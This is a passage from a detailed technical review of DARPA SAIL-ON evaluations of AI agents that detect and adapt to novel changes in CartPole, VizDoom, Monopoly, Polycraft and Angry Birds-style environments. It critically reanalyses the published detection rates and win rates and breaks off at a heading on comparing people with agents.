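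The delays for relation and interaction novelties are also much longer than they appear. The agent detected a medium interaction novelty in only one of 30 trials, so the average delay should be a whole number of episodes, not 5.10. The figure makes sense if the evaluators averaged over all 30 trials and counted the 29 misses as zero. In that case, the delay in the one successful trial was 153 episodes, and the three hard relation novelties took an average of about 74 episodes to detect.

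### The Gaussian comparison

| Novelty | Weibull: CDT share | Weibull: false alarms | Gaussian: CDT share | Gaussian: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 100% | 0% | 72% | 28% |
| Actions | 100% | 0% | 77% | 23% |

The Gaussian version did significantly worse on both measures and did not correctly detect any relation or interaction novelties. For agent and action novelties, its correct detections and false alarms add up to 100%, so it missed none, but it reported novelty too early in about a quarter of the trials. A stricter threshold might have closed some of the gap, but the comparison covers only one setting.

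The Gaussian version also appears to have been somewhat faster than the Weibull version on action novelties, but no faster on agent novelties. Its published average delays are 4.91 episodes for action novelties and 2.67 for agent novelties, against 8.57 and 3.76 for the Weibull version. These averages again appear to count unsuccessful trials as zero, and leaving those trials out raises the Gaussian version's delays to about 6.4 and 3.7 episodes.

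### Balancing against the baseline agent

The WOW agent kept the pole up for longer than the baseline agent on three of the four novelty types. With agent novelties, for example, it averaged 148 steps, compared with the baseline's 120. The exception was action novelties, where it averaged 94 steps and the baseline 96. Boult and colleagues explained that neither agent could handle balls that target the cart, because the balls move too fast for the cart to avoid.

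The WOW agent scored higher because it was better at balancing the pole, so its scores are not evidence of adaptation. Interaction novelties left both agents' balancing unchanged, yet the WOW agent still had a PTI of 0.54, almost the same as its 0.55 for agent novelties. It could also test its actions in a modified copy of the simulator, while the baseline agent had to rely on what it had learned.

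The WOW agent's only built-in response to novelty was to look two steps ahead instead of one, and the test did not separately measure the effect of this change. The developers suggested that an agent could adapt by giving more weight to avoiding collisions, but they did not implement this.

### What "non-nuisance" excludes

In their abstract, Boult and colleagues report that the system detected "nearly 100% of the non-nuisance novelties." Across all four types, it detected 184 of 360, or 51%. The abstract's figure is higher because it excludes nuisance novelties.

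Under their definition, a nuisance novelty meets two conditions. First, the agent is resilient (the paper says "robust"), meaning that its regret, defined here as 1 minus its score, stays within two standard deviations of the normal average. If an agent normally scores 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it counts as resilient if it scores above 0.7. Second, world regret, the evaluators' measure of how badly things went, differs from normal by more than two standard deviations. The evaluators calculate world regret with full knowledge of the novelty, and it can include a penalty for failing to detect the change.

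Their example is a cart that changes color. The agent receives only positions and velocities, so it can't detect the change, and the color doesn't affect the pole. If the evaluators penalize the agent for missing the change, their verdict will conflict with how well it balances the pole. Excluding such a novelty is reasonable, since no agent with the same input could detect it.

The relation and interaction novelties in the test, by contrast, affected what the agent could observe. A tilted floor or a change in friction affects how things move, and coordination between balls shows up in the positions and velocities that the agent receives. Boult and colleagues had expected to detect changes in floor tilt and friction, but suggested that the effects may have been too small to stand out from random collisions and simulator errors. The qualifier therefore excludes both changes that this agent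 missed and changes that no agent could have seen.

They classed relation and interaction novelties as nuisances because the agent was resilient in 99% and 98% of cases. But it was also resilient in 93% of cases with agent novelties, all of which it detected, so by the same standard most of those were nuisances too. This supports another claim in the abstract, that the system detects many nuisance novelties, but it also means that fewer cases support the headline figure. The agent's balancing changed significantly in only about 16% of cases overall, and most of those involved action novelties.

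Whether a novelty is a nuisance depends on the agent and becomes clear only after the agent has faced it. An agent that performs less consistently in the normal world has a larger standard deviation, so more novelties count as nuisances for it. Someone who cares only about keeping the pole up would lose little by ignoring nuisances, but could not identify them in advance. In their conclusion, Boult and colleagues recommended monitoring things that do not seem to matter to the task.

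### How much the developers anticipated

The evaluators and developers, who described themselves as non-overlapping groups at different organizations, wrote the paper together. However, they had worked together on the modified simulator, and no outside group took part in the analysis. The evaluators also judged the agent's descriptions of the novelties, which named the right object and property for all agent and action novelties but for none of the others. The agent did not try to describe the kind of change, such as an increase in speed.

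The developers had designed the 64 measures around broad classes of novelty that they expected, and included the positions of the walls in case the walls moved. Boult and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that it was still consistent with the idea of novelty. The developers did not know how the evaluators had defined dissimilarity or which kinds they would use.

The results support that defense, because the developers guessed wrong about interaction novelties. They thought these involved contact between the balls and the cart, so they expected to detect them from the frequency of collisions and failures. They later concluded that those measures were better suited to action novelties, such as balls that attack the cart, and that interaction novelties probably concerned how the balls behaved toward one another. The agent did not measure that, because it combined the data from all the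 balls into a single set of values. The developers planned to separate the data and look for patterns among the balls.

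## VizDoom: a shooting game whose enemies and rules change

VizDoom is a research version of the 1993 shooting game Doom. The Washington State University team behind 3D CartPole adapted it for SAIL-ON. Team-by-team scores for VizDoom do not appear to be public, and Holder and colleagues' overview leaves out a full review of the program's results. But *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer, 2023) gives figures for how badly particular changes disrupt a baseline agent in VizDoom.

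### The task

At each step, the agent receives a list of values describing the enemies, the items and its own state. It then chooses one of eight actions: move forward, back, left or right; turn 45 degrees left or right; shoot; or do nothing. In the version that Bercasio and colleagues used, each game had four enemies, four health items, four ammunition items and four traps.

The score is the time left at the end of the game divided by the time allowed. If the limit were 60 seconds and the agent won after 15, it would score 0.75. The agent therefore scores higher by finishing sooner, unlike in CartPole, where the goal is to last as long as possible.

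According to the instructions that Washington State University (WSU) published with its software, enemies that are going to shoot act before enemies that are going to move. The obstacles are rounded, so an agent that runs alongside one sometimes gets stuck. The software can also send a picture of the game, and a person can play from the keyboard to see what a novelty is like.

The public software includes sample novelties for all eight types in the hierarchy, each in easy, medium and hard versions. To use invented examples, a new kind of item would be an object novelty, and an unusually fast enemy would be an agent novelty. Enemies that started shooting one another would be an interaction novelty, and enemies that guarded the health items instead of attacking the player would be a goal novelty.

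WSU's documentation for its other game, *CartPole Domain*, shows how the team defined its difficulty grades. In one event novelty, extra balls appear every three time steps in the easy version and at every step in the hard one. In an action novelty, each ball has a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of initially moving toward the cart, depending on the grade. A harder grade means a bigger change, which is often easier to notice. If the sealed CartPole test used these settings, that would explain why the WOW agent detected the hard action novelties fastest.

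By default, the first 30% of the games in a trial are normal. In informed trials, the software signals to the agent whether each game is novel and can add hints about the type of novelty, then the thing affected, the property that changed and the direction of the change. A full CartPole hint, for example, is that the cart's mass has increased. With every option switched on, five out of six trials are informed.

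### Which changes disturb a baseline agent

Bercasio and colleagues wanted to invent novelties faster and with less influence from what a human designer happens to think of. They used a program based on the framework by Molineaux and colleagues. A developer first writes a formal description of the game, listing its objects, their properties, and the conditions and effects of each action or event. The program then changes random parts of this description, for example by attaching a new effect to an existing action. The program has no measure of what makes a game interesting, so a person has to sort through the results.

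The researchers recommended generating at least 100 candidates at a time. A developer took about 30 minutes to pick a promising one and another 20 to 60 minutes to write it into the real game. The developer then ran a baseline agent with and without the change, and revised or discarded the novelty if the agent's performance stayed about the same. The process took two to four hours per novelty, not counting the formal description.

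For VizDoom, researchers trained a reinforcement learning agent on 100 normal games. They then ran 1,000 normal games and 1,000 games with each of six changes.

| Change | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| The player loses 1 health point every 7 steps | 52.6% |
| The player loses an ammunition clip every 40 steps | 46.0% |
| The game turns the player 90 degrees every 3 steps | 39.8% |
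| The player loses 1 health point after moving | 31.5% |
| The player loses 2 health points after turning | 0.4% |
| The game turns the player another 15 degrees left after each turn | 0.0% |

The agent won no games under the last change, even though that change takes away no health or ammunition. The agent had learned to aim in steps of 45 degrees, and those steps no longer pointed it in the direction it expected.

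In Monopoly, a reinforcement learning agent played three identical opponents and won an average of 6,943 out of 10,000 normal games. The researchers tested 12 changes to the game, each in three tournaments of 10,000 games. Eleven changed the agent's number of wins by more than 9%, which the researchers called high viability. The other, a $500 charge for passing GO, raised the agent's wins by 4% to 5%.

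Giving every player $1,000 for passing GO cut the agent's wins by about a fifth, presumably because richer opponents are harder to bankrupt. The most damaging change was a rule that players pay rent only when the property's owner is in jail, which left the agent winning fewer than one game in 1,000.

All 18 changes affected performance, but the developers had selected them for that purpose. The paper does not report how many candidates they rejected, so it gives no estimate of what share of possible changes would affect performance. It does show why evaluators cannot simply choose changes at random, because a change that leaves the agent's usual strategy as good as before does not test its ability to adapt.

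Bercasio and colleagues set three conditions for a useful novelty:

- It must be relevant, meaning that it affects performance.
- It must be noticeable, meaning that it changes what the agent observes.
- It must be controllable, meaning that it changes how well different strategies work.

*Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation*, an earlier paper by Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues, automated the check for relevance using a simple planning agent in a simulated environment. The win rates in the 2023 study also test only relevance, and the rent rule shows why that is not enough. This version of Monopoly released players from jail after one turn, so rent would seldom have been due and few players would have gone bankrupt. Perhaps no agent could have won many games under that rule. Likewise, the VizDoom agent's 0% doesn't show whether a better agent could have recovered.

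### How Coltrane revises its model

Coltrane, an agent from Charles River Analytics, tries to work out what has changed and then plan around it. Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) say in *Coltrane* that the agent works in any domain for which it has an ordinary description of how the world behaves.

That description is a program that predicts what each action will do. It is probabilistic, meaning it can make random choices and assign a probability to each outcome. For example, a program for rolling a die gives each number from 1 to 6 a probability of one sixth.

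*An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*, a 2022 symposium paper by Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the agent. This version reports novelty when none of its current hypotheses can explain what it has observed. A single roll of 8 on a six-sided die is enough. A loaded die takes longer to detect, because the agent has to collect rolls until a statistical test rules out a fair one.

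Coltrane then looks for small changes to its program that would explain the new observations. It keeps several candidates at once and drops those that later observations contradict. If none survives, it tries further changes. The developers reasoned that a novelty in a familiar domain is usually a small change. That assumption suits SAIL-ON's tests, where an evaluator edits a working game, but it might suit a real environment less well if many things change together.

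The last VizDoom change in the table above can illustrate the process. This is an invented example, not a test that the developers reported, and it assumes that the agent can observe which way it faces. The agent turns left, expects to rotate 45 degrees, and rotates 60. Four small changes to its program would each account for this:

| Possible change | Next left turn | Next right turn | Doing nothing |
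|---|---|---|---|
| Left turns are now 60 degrees | 60° left | 45° right | No rotation |
| All turns are a third larger | 60° left | 60° right | No rotation |
| Each turn adds 15 degrees to the left | 60° left | 30° right | No rotation |
| The player drifts 15 degrees left at every step | 60° left | 30° right | 15° left |

Another left turn would not help, since all four candidates predict the same result. If the agent turns right and rotates 30 degrees, that eliminates the first two. If it then does nothing and stays still, only the third candidate, the correct one, remains.

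The agent can now plan with the corrected program. Suppose an enemy stands 90 degrees to its left. Under the old program, the agent would turn left twice, end up 120 degrees to the left, and shoot past the enemy. Under the new one, it can turn left twice and right once, because 60 + 60 − 30 = 90.

Coltrane finds such plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible sequences of actions by simulating them. Each round has four steps:

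1. Starting from the current situation, the search follows the most promising actions it has already tried.
2. It adds an action it has not tried at that point.
3. It plays on from there with a simple strategy, such as random moves, to estimate how good the result is.
4. It uses that estimate to update the value of every action that led there.

To choose among actions in the first step, Coltrane uses a standard rule called UCT, which picks the action with the highest value of:

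average reward + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

Here N is the number of times the search has visited the situation, n is the number of times it has tried the action there, and c sets how much the search explores. The first term favors actions that have gone well, and the second favors actions the search has seldom tried.

The agent also uses rules of thumb to guide the search. In Monopoly, it favors groups of properties with high rents relative to their prices. The rule uses the rents and prices in the current program, so a newly discovered rent immediately changes which properties the agent favors.

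### Coltrane's results in Monopoly

The 2025 paper reports that Coltrane recovered its earlier performance, and sometimes exceeded it, in both a formal external evaluation and the developers' own demonstrations. The 2022 paper has detailed figures for Monopoly and Polycraft, but no VizDoom test.

For their own Monopoly test, the developers chose 11 changes to cover what Coltrane could detect and reason about. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. For each change, they also ran 100 games with Coltrane's novelty detection off and 100 with it on.

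| Change | Detection F1 | Games to characterize | Wins, detection off | Wins, detection on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair cards cost more | 0 | Never | 45 | 38 |
| Boardwalk and Park Place swap positions | 1.00 | 2 | 45 | 40 |
| Dice have different probabilities | 0.67 | 25 | 52 | 50 |
| Taxes are higher | 0.89 | 4 | 40 | 41 |
| Rent on Virginia Avenue is 10 times higher | 1.00 | 2 | 45 | 48 |
| Railroads cost 4.5 times as much | 1.00 | 4 | 50 | 54 |
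| Players roll one die | 0.67 | 100 | 52 | 59 |
| Three properties change color | 1.00 | 3 | 39 | 45 |
| Rents on Indiana Avenue are higher | 1.00 | 2 | 34 | 45 |
| Red properties cost a quarter as much and earn 10 times the rent | 0.95 | 2 | 43 | 64 |
| Boardwalk covers 10 spaces | 1.00 | 4 | 39 | 61 |

Coltrane won 545 of 1,100 games with detection on and 484 with it off. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.01), and it is evidence of adaptation because only the detection setting differed.

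The last two changes accounted for 43 of the 61 extra wins and were the only ones with individually significant results. Across the other nine, Coltrane won 420 of 900 games with detection on and 402 with it off, a difference that chance could easily produce. Coltrane never detected the costlier repair cards, yet it won seven fewer games on that change with detection on, which suggests how much the results for a single change can vary. The slow response to a single die is odd, because the paper describes a change in the number of dice as quick to detect.

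For the sealed evaluation, the team that built the Monopoly simulator ran about 120 trials of 20 games each. The team used class, attribute and representation novelties and later revealed only a few of them to the developers. Coltrane reported the novelty in 66% of novel games. It took an average of 0.32 games in the trials where it detected anything. The headline average of 6.79 games also includes trials where it detected nothing. Some trials had no novelty, to check for false alarms, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate.

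Coltrane won 50.0% of its games before the novelty and 51.8% after, about three times as many as each opponent. Loyall and colleagues reported that its win rate dropped and then recovered quickly as it worked out what had changed. The sealed test didn't compare Coltrane with a version that had detection switched off, so the averages don't show how much of that performance came from adaptation. But the evaluators tried to choose changes that would badly hurt the performance of an agent that ignored them.

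### A harmless change that stopped Coltrane

In Polycraft, the agent has to gather wood and rubber and craft them into a pogo stick. Independent evaluators again ran about 120 sealed trials of 20 games. Coltrane reported 64% of the novelties, nearly always in the first novel game. It completed the pogo stick in 34% of novel games, but the paper doesn't give its completion rate before the novelty, so the size of any drop is unknown.

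Coltrane detected all eight changes in the developers' own Polycraft test. On five, its score over the last 10 games was close to or slightly above its normal average of 173,000 points. It scored 62,000 when some oak trees became jungle trees, even though the new trees made rubber easier to collect, and zero when fences surrounded the trees.

Coltrane also scored zero when the outer walls of the arena changed from bedrock to another kind of block. The walls play no part in making a pogo stick, so an agent that ignored them could presumably have carried on as usual. Loyall and colleagues thought that Coltrane's planner had run out of time because the change gave it too many objects to form hypotheses about. The attempt to handle the change therefore appears to have caused the failure. A filter like the one in the 2023 study, which measures relevance with a baseline agent, would probably have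 discarded this novelty.

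## Monopoly: changed rents, dice and boards

The Information Sciences Institute (ISI) at the University of Southern California (USC) ran SAIL-ON's Monopoly tests on GNOME (Generating Novelty in Open-world Multi-agent Environments), a simulator it had built. Coltrane's sealed Monopoly test used GNOME, and Bercasio and colleagues used it to measure the effect of changed rules. The fullest public results are for an agent from Arizona State University (ASU) and Tufts University. In a sealed evaluation published in 2021, it won more games than its competitors under almost every kind of novelty, including kinds that it detected correctly in only a third of trials.

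### The simulator

Monopoly has four players, who move around a board of 40 squares, buy properties and charge rent to anyone who lands on them. The last player who is not bankrupt wins. A player who owns every property of one color has a monopoly on that color and can build houses and hotels there, which raises the rent steeply. Players also collect $200 each time they pass GO, but a player with no other income seldom stays in the game for long.

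GNOME's code is public, and researchers at Purdue University collaborated on it, according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *Generating Novelty in Open-world Multi-agent Environments*. The evaluators can change almost anything in the game. An article by one of the developers for the World Economic Forum (2021) mentions a wealth tax and rent control. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* describes three changes from a public demonstration:

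- The game uses three to five dice instead of two. A player on Park Place can then no longer reach Boardwalk, two squares ahead, on the next roll. Monopolies on neighboring properties earn less as a result, while the four railroads, which are spread around the board, remain valuable.
- Each of the two tax squares grows to five squares. A player can now owe $200 several times in one lap and needs to keep more cash.
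- Every property turns green except Boardwalk and Park Place, which leaves only two possible monopolies. If different players own those two, neither will sell, and the payments for passing GO can keep the game going forever.

Whether a change matters depends on small details. Turning both Boardwalk and Park Place lime green leaves the best strategy the same, but if only Boardwalk changes color, its owner can build there without buying Park Place.

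### The test

For the sealed evaluations, ISI used a private novelty generator with about 45 to 50 novelties. It published a different generator so teams could test their own agents. After an evaluation, it sometimes released a few of the private novelties to help teams improve. Developers therefore had some idea of what later evaluations might include, though the remaining novelties stayed secret.

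A novelty could vary from game to game within a 100-game trial. For example, the simulator might pick three, four or five dice at the start of each game.

The tested agent's three opponents, called baseline players, follow fixed rules and do not adapt, so a novelty can raise the agent's win rate by making them play worse. The win rate also depends on how strong the opponents are. The ASU-Tufts agent won 76.5% of normal games against three baseline players, but when the evaluators put two copies of it in the same game, the copies won 40.8% and 39.4%.

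The strength of the baseline players is unclear. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* describes opponents that build, mortgage and trade. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, the paper on the ASU-Tufts agent, calls them simple baseline agents. GNOME also includes a much weaker player named "simple," which never trades or builds and goes bankrupt rather than sell a property.

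### How the ASU-Tufts agent chooses a move

The agent looks one move ahead. For each available move, such as buying a property or building a house, it estimates the value of the position that would follow. The developers chose not to search further because one roll, card or decision by an opponent can change that value completely. Players can also act during one another's turns, which multiplies the possibilities, and the evaluators allowed only three hours per game. Training a large neural network to judge positions was also impractical because the developers did not know which rules to train it on.

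The value of a position is the sum of four terms:

value = assets + short-term rent + long-term rent + monopoly potential

- Assets are the value of the properties that the agent owns and has not mortgaged.
- Short-term rent is what the agent expects to collect over the next five turns, minus what it expects to pay. The agent calculates each player's chance of landing on each property from the dice, and assumes that nobody buys or builds in the meantime.
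- Long-term rent is the same difference over five laps of the board. Here the agent treats every property as equally likely.
- Monopoly potential is the rent that the agent could earn from its most promising color. The agent first estimates its money after five laps, and then works out the rent it could charge if it spent all of that on completing the color and building there. It halves the result for each property it still lacks, so owning two of three properties halves the rent and owning one of three quarters it.

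The published formula counts cash only toward monopoly potential, so the agent has a reason to pass up a property and save for one that would complete a color group.

Before comparing values, the agent rejects any move that could bankrupt it. A move must pass two checks:

cash + expected rent income − expected rent payments − cost of the move ≥ reserve

cash + expected rent income + part of the mortgage value of its properties − cost of the move − highest possible rent > 0

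The first check covers unlucky cards. The second covers landing on an opponent's most expensive property in the next round.

The formula contains few fixed numbers. It uses the rents, prices and color groups the agent has recorded, so updating the record changes the agent's decisions. GNOME supplies some of these values with every position. The agent has to infer others, such as how much the bank pays for a property, from what happens in the game.

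For the dice, the agent keeps a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about probabilities that add up to 1. It combines its prior belief with the rolls it has seen and uses the most probable values. Suppose the prior counts as much as 10 rolls of each number on a six-sided die, a figure invented for this example:

estimated probability of a number = (10 + times rolled) ÷ (60 + total rolls)

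Before the first roll, the estimated probability of each number is one sixth. If 30 of the first 60 rolls are sixes, the estimate for a six rises to 40 ÷ 120, or one third. A few lucky rolls have little effect on the estimate, but it shifts further with every game if the die is loaded.

### How a changed rent or die alters a purchase

In this invented example, the agent has $500 and lands on an unowned property that costs $200. It has a 15% chance of landing on an opponent's hotel in the next round, where the rent is $400, so it expects to pay $60. It also expects to collect $40, counts $150 in mortgage value and keeps a reserve of $200. A novelty then raises the hotel's rent to $600, which raises the expected payment to $90.

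| Check | Hotel rent of $400 | Hotel rent of $600 |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve: at least $200 | 500 + 40 − 60 − 200 = 280: pass | 500 + 40 − 90 − 200 = 250: pass |
| Highest rent: above $0 | 500 + 40 + 150 − 200 − 400 = 90: pass | 500 + 40 + 150 − 200 − 600 = −110: fail |

The agent can consider buying the property at the old rent, but it rejects the purchase at the new rent. An agent that still assumed the old rent might buy the property, land on the hotel and go bankrupt.

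Dice affect the agent's purchases by changing the expected short-term rent. Suppose the agent can afford one house, which would add $60 to the rent of either of two properties, one seven squares ahead of an opponent and the other four squares ahead. With two dice, the opponent has a 6 in 36 chance of rolling seven and a 3 in 36 chance of rolling four, so the house would earn an expected $10 on the first property and $5 on the second. With one die, the opponent can't roll a seven and has a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a four, so the expected earnings become $0 and $10. If the other terms are equal, the agent then builds on the second property instead of the first.

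### Results of the sealed evaluation

The evaluators compared the agent with those of other SAIL-ON teams. Detection in the table is the CDT share.

| Novelty | Difficulty | Detection | Best competitor's detection | Win rate | Best competitor's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Class | Easy | 40.0% | 20.0% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Class | Medium | 46.7% | 20.0% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
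| Class | Hard | 48.0% | 24.0% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attribute | Easy | 90.3% | 80.0% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Attribute | Medium | 90.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Attribute | Hard | 75.0% | 20.0% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Representation | Easy | 52.0% | 3.3% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Representation | Medium | 32.0% | 13.3% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| Representation | Hard | 32.0% | 20.0% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

The agent correctly detected attribute novelties in 75% to 90% of trials, class novelties in 40% to 48%, and representation novelties in 32% to 52%. The higher rate for attribute novelties is consistent with the agent's design, since it records rents, prices and similar values and checks them for changes.

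The number of trials per row may have been small. The detection figures match counts such as 28 of 31 trials and 12 of 25, or multiples of these. With 25 trials, a result of 48% has a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The differences among the three grades of class novelty therefore mean little, but the gap between attribute novelties and the others is more reliable. One competitor figure, 58.448% before rounding, appears for both easy class and easy representation novelties, which may be a copying error.

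### Why detection and winning diverged in two rows

The agent won 81.6% of games with hard representation novelties, a higher share than it won without novelty, although it correctly detected the novelty in only 32% of trials. The other 68% could be all misses, all false alarms, or a mixture, because the table has no column for false alarms.

The agent may also have adjusted without reporting novelty. If GNOME supplied a new board layout, the value formula could use it immediately, even if the agent's estimate of novelty didn't cross the threshold. Some layouts may not have affected its strategy, or may have hurt the baseline players more than the agent. The published averages are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

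The agent correctly detected 48% of hard class novelties but won only 28.9% of its games with them, close to the 25% average for each of four equally good players. The developers didn't explain the low win rate. The value formula may be able to use a new rent but have no term for a new kind of thing. In a hypothetical game with bonds that paid interest, the agent could notice the bonds but assign them no value.

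A competitor won 43.2% of games in that row, so a better response was possible if it faced the same novelties. The table also lists 24% as the best competitor's detection rate, but this isn't evidence that a single rival detected less and won more, because the two figures may belong to different agents. The developers did not name the competitors, and the evaluators had tested agents from at least three teams. If the table gives the highest competing score in each cell, one team may have detected the most hard class novelties and another won the most games.

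Picking the best competing score for each cell would also make the competition look stronger than any single team was. If the developers instead used one competitor's scores throughout the table, a team not shown might have beaten their agent in some rows.

### A second account with lower detection scores

The same group published the evaluation again in *An Architecture for Novelty Handling in a Multi-Agent Stochastic Environment* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2022), which gives averages for each novelty type. They reported 500 trials with more than 50 novelties. The win rates for the agent and the best competitor match the averages of the 2021 table to two decimal places, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same games, although their detection figures differ.

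| Novelty | Agent, 2021 average | Agent, 2022 paper | Best competitor, 2021 average | Best competitor, 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 44.9% | 30.9% | 21.3% | 14.8% |
| Attribute | 85.1% | 71.9% | 63.3% | 67.7% |
| Representation | 38.7% | 23.3% | 12.2% | 9.4% |

Between the two papers, the agent's scores fell by about 14 points and the competitor's attribute score rose, which cut the agent's lead on attribute novelties from 22 points to four. A stricter count would explain the agent's lower scores but not the competitor's higher one, and both papers define the measure in nearly the same words. The order of the three novelty types is the same in both papers, but the exact percentages are doubtful.

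The 2022 averages also obscure the most striking result, the agent's 28.9% win rate on hard class novelties. Across all class novelties, the agent won 55.0% of games and the best competitor won 54.5%.

### An agent that retrains

*Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, a paper from a team at Georgia Tech, describes a test in which ISI created versions of Monopoly with different novelties and told the agent's developers only that rules or properties of the board might change. The agent detected 73.8% of the novelties and raised no false alarms. Its win rate did not always fall when it missed novelties, which suggested to the developers that some of them required no new strategy.

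The agent stores the game as two knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts such as the price of Baltic Avenue. One describes the state of the game and the other its rules. The agent treats a new or missing link in either graph as a sign of novelty. For changes in the dice, it waits until it has seen enough rolls to be confident that the probabilities have shifted.

Once it detects a novelty, the agent is supposed to update its rules and to practice in imaginary games between moves. The developers tested parts of this design separately. In a test they ran themselves, they raised the price of some properties to $1,499 or cut the rent of some to zero, then compared a reinforcement learning agent that used the state graph with one that didn't.

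Both agents won about 48% of games against a rule-based opponent before the change and about 25% immediately after it. With further training, both returned to about 50%, but the agent with the graph recovered faster. This is evidence that the graph speeds up retraining. However, the agents trained outside the test games, which SAIL-ON's evaluations did not allow. The developers also did not use the imaginary games in this comparison.

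### The later ASU-Tufts evaluation

*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* reports that ISI tested a revised ASU-Tufts agent on action, interaction and relation novelties. ISI ran at least 600 trials of 100 games each.

The revised agent predicts the state of the game after each action and compares its prediction with the state GNOME reports. Suppose a player with $500 pays the fine to leave jail, which is normally $50. The agent predicts a balance of $450, but GNOME reports $477. The agent then tries every fine from $1 to $500 and keeps those that would produce $477. Only $23 does, so the agent records that as the new fine.

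The developers searched for such explanations using answer set programming, in which a programmer writes logical rules and a solver finds all the solutions that satisfy them. Because the solver could be very slow, they used ordinary Python code for detection in the sealed test.

The agent also now plans by simulating several moves with the updated rules before it applies a value formula similar to the old one. The developers kept these simulations short to save time and to limit the damage if the agent had misunderstood the novelty.

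The table converts the paper's scores, which use the fixed 65% baseline, back into win rates.

| Novelty | Difficulty | Detection | False alarms | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Easy | 100% | 0% | 92.0% | 98.7% |
| Action | Medium | 100% | 0% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Action | Hard | 100% | 0% | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Interaction | Easy | 100% | 0% | 80.8% | 84.8% |
| Interaction | Medium | 100% | 0% | 92.8% | 87.2% |
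| Interaction | Hard | 100% | 0% | 79.2% | 73.6% |
| Relation | Easy | 100% | 0% | 95.6% | 95.2% |
| Relation | Medium | 100% | 0% | 86.0% | 79.2% |
| Relation | Hard | 80% | 0% | 97.6% | 94.4% |

Detection was far better than in the first evaluation, but both the agent and the novelties had changed. The results do not show how much of the improvement came from the agent's new design and how much came from the examples ISI had released between the evaluations.

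In each row, the win rate changed by at most seven percentage points after the novelty. These changes are small compared with the differences between rows before the novelty, when the win rate ranged from 79.2% to 97.6% even though every row should have been ordinary Monopoly. The evaluators did not publish results for the same agent without its novelty handling.

The developers made that comparison themselves, with novelties they knew:

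| Novelty | Win rate with novelty handling | Win rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 83.2% | 76.4% |
| Relation | 81.9% | 68.5% |
| Interaction | 89.6% | 72.5% |

Thai and colleagues had found differences of seven to 14 points in similar tests they ran themselves. One of their novelties banned building on a certain color. An agent that knows about the ban can stop investing in that color instead of buying properties it can never develop. These comparisons are better evidence of adaptation than the sealed win rates, but they are less convincing because the developers knew the novelties in advance.

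Much of the agent's success came from playing ordinary Monopoly well. The developers put two copies of it in games with a fixed-rule player and a reinforcement learning agent from *Decision Making in Monopoly using a Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2021). The copies won 43.7% and 42.4% of the games, and the reinforcement learning agent won 12.1%.

### Changes that the agent never encountered

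The developers said the agent missed the relation novelties it did because the situations that would have revealed them did not arise. In one of their examples, a player who builds on one property of a certain color must build on all the others of that color in the same move or lose the building. If this rule applies only to the green properties, which are expensive and hard to collect, the agent may play a whole trial without owning the full set and so have no chance to discover the rule.

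Thai and colleagues described a similar problem with changes to the price of selling a hotel, because an agent that has built a hotel is usually winning and has no reason to sell it. In their own tests, the agent took an average of 2.4 to 2.6 games to detect changes to the effects or conditions of an action, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 games for new entities and changes that happened without any action. They reported a CDT share of 100% for all of these, but they counted all 10 series of games with the same novelty as one trial, so detecting the novelty in one series was enough, provided there were no false alarms.

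The agent chose its moves to win and did not deliberately look for changes. Thai and colleagues suggested having it try actions it had not taken before. They expected this to make it lose some games at first, but thought it might help later if the agent found a novelty it could use.

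## Angry Birds-style physics: new objects and new forces

In Angry Birds, the player shoots birds from a slingshot at pigs sheltering among blocks and platforms. The Australian National University (ANU) built SAIL-ON's physics domain on Science Birds, an open-source research copy of the game. ANU researchers also used it to test 47 people and 11 AI agents on eight changes to its objects and forces. People correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, compared with about 45% for the best agents. By the end of a trial, people passed 84% of the changed levels, compared with 44% for the best agents.

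### What the agent does and sees

For each shot, the agent chooses where to release the bird and, if the bird has a special power, when to activate it. It cannot steer the bird in flight. It passes a level if it destroys all the pigs with the birds it has.

Xue, Pinto and colleagues write in *Science Birds Novelty* that the agent can request a screenshot or a list of the objects on screen at any time. The list gives each object's outline, colors and identification number. The numbers let the agent follow a falling block from one moment to the next without computer vision. The list leaves out mass, friction and other properties that a person could not see, so the agent has to estimate them.

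A program that won two level-design competitions generates unlimited normal levels for training. The researchers design each novelty themselves by editing the game's code. They can change a number, such as a bird's bounciness, add a new kind of object, or change the goal so that the player must destroy wooden blocks instead of pigs. They also decide where the novelty appears in a level and when it begins in a trial.

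### Visible and hidden changes

Two of the 12 sample novelties that Xue and colleagues list involve blocks that behave like wood with a linear drag of 25 instead of 1. Linear drag slows a moving object in proportion to its speed. Ignoring friction, a block that starts at 10 units per second slides 10 units with a drag of 1, but only 0.4 units with a drag of 25. One novelty gives the higher drag to the ordinary wooden blocks, while the other leaves them unchanged and adds a new type of block that has it.

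An agent can detect the new type of block before shooting by comparing it with the types it knows, although it can't yet tell how the block behaves. The altered wood looks like any other wood, so to detect that change the agent has to hit a wooden block and notice that it slides less far than expected. An agent that shoots only at exposed pigs might never notice the change.

A visible change can also be harmless. In another of the samples, small pigs get a new appearance and are otherwise the same.

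### People and agents on the same changes

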